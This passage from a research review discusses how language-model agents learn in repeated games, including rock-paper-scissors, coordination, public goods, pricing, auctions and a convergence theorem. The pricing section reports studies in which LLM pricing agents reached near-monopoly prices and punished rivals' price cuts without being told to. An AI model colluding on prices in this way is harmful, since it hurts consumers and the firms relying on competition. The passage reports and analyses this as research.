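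Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, collected 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 programs, some of which followed fixed patterns while others tracked the player's habits. They then used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites code, to search beyond existing learning rules for short programs that predicted each player's choices.

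Every behavioural model predicted better than equilibrium, which gives each move a probability of one-third. The programs that AlphaEvolve found also predicted better than a version of EWA that kept separate attractions for each recent history. The simplest good programs combined the two kinds of learning by recording how well each move had done and forecasting the opponent's moves.

Players differed mainly in how detailed their forecasts were. The program for people tracked only how often the opponent made each move. The programs for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash tracked how often each move followed each previous move, and the one for GPT 5.1 was more detailed still. For example, an opponent might go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, following this order 90% of the time. The opponent uses each move a third of the time overall, so counting moves doesn't help predict the next one,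 but a player who tracks which move follows which can predict nine moves out of ten.

This may explain why those three models found the patterns sooner than people and won more often against the patterned opponents, though people eventually won about as often. The value-learning part of their program could have picked up the same patterns more slowly, because it kept separate values for each pair of previous moves.

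None of these programs included the possibility that the opponent was also modelling the player, but the rule that best described GPT-5 in the other study did. The two studies used different opponents and versions of the model, and the AlphaEvolve search favoured simple programs, so it is hard to say how deeply these models reason about an opponent. Wang and colleagues present their programs as hypotheses that predict well and don't claim that the language models work this way internally.

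### Agreeing on a convention

In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026), groups of 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents tried to coordinate. In each round, two neighbours in a network each chose one of ten letters. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt showed each agent its last two, five or ten interactions.

Their example of a prompt shows how the two kinds of learning differ. An agent chose M when its partner chose Y, then P when its partner chose P, then P when its partner chose J. By the study's formulas, the letters now have these values:

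| Letter | Fictitious play | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 25 |
| Y or J | 0 | 0 |
| M | −50 | −50 |
| A letter nobody has used | −50 | 0 |

Only fictitious play separates Y and J, which partners have chosen, from the letters that nobody has used.

Fictitious play gave higher probabilities to the agents' actual choices at every memory length, and its advantage was greatest when agents saw only two interactions. But agents were prompted to decide which letter was most likely to succeed, which is close to asking them for a forecast. A prompt that only listed past payoffs might have produced different behaviour. The pattern probably isn't limited to Gemini, since Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini made the same choice in about 95% of 240 sampled situations.

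More history didn't always help. In networks without tight clusters, agents that saw two past interactions matched 99.6% of the time by the end, but those that saw ten matched only 85.2% of the time. The longer record still included partners' old choices after they had switched to new ones. In the rock-paper-scissors study, the open model GPT OSS 120B also won less often as its games went on, and the researchers suspect it handled the growing history badly. An analyst needs to know how many past rounds an agent's prompt contains before predicting how the agent will adapt.

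### Keeping the same depth of reasoning

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues that some models' depth of reasoning depends on the type of game but then stays fixed. The main evidence comes from a ten-round public goods game in which four players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to contribute. Each contributed token pays 0.4 to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 overall. People typically start by contributing about half their tokens and then give less. In the data used for comparison, their contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The average contributions of Qwen 2.5 models rose slightly over the rounds at every size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

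The largest model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but it generally didn't cut its contribution in an announced last round. This supports the idea that it reacted to the type of game without working backwards from the end.

The rising contributions are weaker evidence that the models couldn't adapt. When told what others contributed on average, the largest model gave between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens more for each extra token from the others, about as much as people do. But in the repeated game, it played against copies of itself. If all the copies contribute similar amounts, each has little to react to, and contributions may stay level even if the copies respond to one another.

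Teo's paper is a working draft on one family of fairly small models. GPT-5's results in the inspection game and rock-paper-scissors show that its conclusion doesn't extend to all language models.

### Prices and bids that stay away from equilibrium

Two agents that adapt to each other may learn to avoid competing. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language models set prices for competing firms. After each period, an agent saw every firm's price and the demand for its own product. Its instructions were to maximise long-term profit, with no mention of cooperating or punishing rivals. The agents quickly reached prices well above the single-period equilibrium. The results were similar in first-price auctions, where Q-learners had also bid low, and in pricing with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

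Small differences in the prompt's wording affected the firms' profits. One prompt repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to monopoly levels.

The researchers then tested whether fear of a price war was one of the causes. They rewound a simulation, replaced the agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and let the simulation continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Agents also tended to answer a rival's low price with low prices of their own for several periods, though this response gradually weakened.

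Neither pure reinforcement nor belief-based learning that looks only one round ahead can explain this concern about later retaliation. But high prices sustained by the threat of retaliation can be an equilibrium of the repeated game, so agents that depart from the one-period equilibrium aren't necessarily irrational. A language model with the price history in its prompt can make such threats, unlike the memoryless Q-learners described earlier.

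Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, show how much the stated objective matters. In one of their games, agents bid for a resource and each receives a share in proportion to its bid. When two agents each value the whole resource at 2, both bid 0.5 in equilibrium and earn 0.5. Agents told to consider only the current round settled at equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total over ten rounds, and advised that lower bids would help both sides, learned to bid much less.

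If both bid 0.1, each earns 0.90. An agent that switched to 0.35 would earn about 1.21 in that round, so agents that considered only one round would not keep bidding low. But the prompt included explicit advice to match low bids and punish high ones. Agents with the longer horizon but no such advice tended to change their bids very slowly. The experiment therefore shows that these agents can carry out a cooperative plan, whereas Fish and colleagues provide better evidence that models will find one by themselves.

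### An argument that reasoning agents approach equilibrium

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, argues that language models can approach equilibrium over repeated rounds without any special training. The argument builds on Kalai and Lehrer's theorem about players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. That theorem requires exact best responses, which is unrealistic for a model whose output is partly random. Kang instead treats this randomness as a way of sampling from the model's beliefs:

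1. The agent has a list of strategies that its opponent might be using, and updates the probability of each after every round.
2. It draws one strategy at random according to these probabilities and plays the best response to it.
3. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, the expected loss from using one draw instead of the whole belief is at most the chance that two independent draws would differ. With two strategies at 90% and 10%, that chance is 18%, so the loss is at most 0.18. At 99% and 1%, it is at most about 0.02.
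4. Kang assumes that the true strategy is on the list and that play eventually rules out every alternative that would matter for the agent's response. The loss then shrinks towards zero.
5. Since each player now predicts the others accurately and responds almost optimally, play comes close to an equilibrium of the repeated game. This holds along the path of play that actually occurs, and the agents may still be wrong about moves that nobody makes.

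Under similar conditions, a simpler agent that predicts only the next move and responds to it should reach an equilibrium of the single-round game. It has no reason to sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards.

Kang tested these predictions with Qwen 3.5-27B in five repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Every agent was given a description of a cooperative strategy and prompted to expect its opponent to follow it. Agents using the full procedure followed the cooperative path in at least 99.5% of late rounds in every game. A plain agent and one that predicted only the next move never did. When agents had to learn their own payoffs from noisy observations, those using the full procedure still scored 73% to 79%, compared with at most 15% for the others.

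These results support the procedure, but they don't show that an ordinary language model follows it. The model only had to pick the opponent's likely strategy from a short list. Added software then simulated the possible responses and chose the best one. The plain agent ran with its usual reasoning switched off, so its failures don't show what the model could do with normal settings.

The inspection game tests more directly whether models update their beliefs. DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 without a forecast instruction failed it because they kept shirking while the employer kept catching them. GPT-5 came much closer to what the argument requires. But neither the inspection game nor rock-paper-scissors can test the theorem's conclusion, because the theorem excludes games in which equilibrium requires random choices. Bluffing games such as poker would be difficult for the same reason.

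Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't determine which of the repeated game's many equilibria the agents will approach, or how many rounds they will need.

### What hidden types would add

Kang's theorem also does not cover hidden types. In the version with unknown payoffs, each agent learns its own payoffs but not its opponent's. One test game, Lemons, is named after the problem of selling used cars of unknown quality, but quality in this game is not a hidden type, because the seller chooses it each round and the buyer sees it afterwards.

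With private information, an agent has to learn both its opponent's type and how each type behaves from the same moves. Suppose a buyer bargains every day with one seller, whose cost is either $30 or $60 with equal odds. The buyer offers $50 three times, and the seller refuses each time. A seller with a cost of $60 would always refuse. If a seller with a cost of $30 refuses 40% of the time to make its cost seem higher, there is a 94% chance that the cost is $60. If it refuses 90% of the time, the chance is only 58%. The buyer therefore can't judge the seller's cost without some idea of how often a low-cost seller refuses. Pure reinforcement and fictitious play avoid this problem by recording only payoffs or past moves, but that means they can't use the refusals to infer the seller's cost.

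The resource-bidding study comes closest to this situation, because agents didn't know how much their rivals valued the resource. Yao and colleagues inferred from the agents' written reasoning, which may not be what determined their bids, that they usually assumed a rival's valuation was the same as their own. When results contradicted this assumption, the agents relied less on their estimate of the rival's payoff. In the server auction, an agent with an $80 valuation that made the same assumption might expect its rival to bid almost $80 and bid almost $80 itself, although the equilibrium bid is $40.

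GPT-5's performance in rock-paper-scissors is more encouraging. By the end of 40 rounds, its choices implied more accurate beliefs about how many steps ahead the opponent was thinking than people's choices did. Like learning a player's type, this requires inferring a fixed, hidden fact from a series of moves, although the opponent's depth of reasoning isn't a type in the usual sense because it doesn't change anyone's payoffs.

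The bargaining example suggests a test. An analyst could show copies of an agent the same three refusals and tell them all that a seller with a cost of $30 refuses 40% of $50 offers. The analyst would then tell half the copies that the seller has the same cost every day, and the other half that it draws a new cost each morning. A fourth offer of $50 has a 4% chance of success in the first case and a 30% chance in the second. An agent that infers types should treat the two cases differently, but pure reinforcement and fictitious play predict the same offer in both. Because language models are sensitive to wording, the analyst should also check that an irrelevant sentence of the same length doesn't change the offer.
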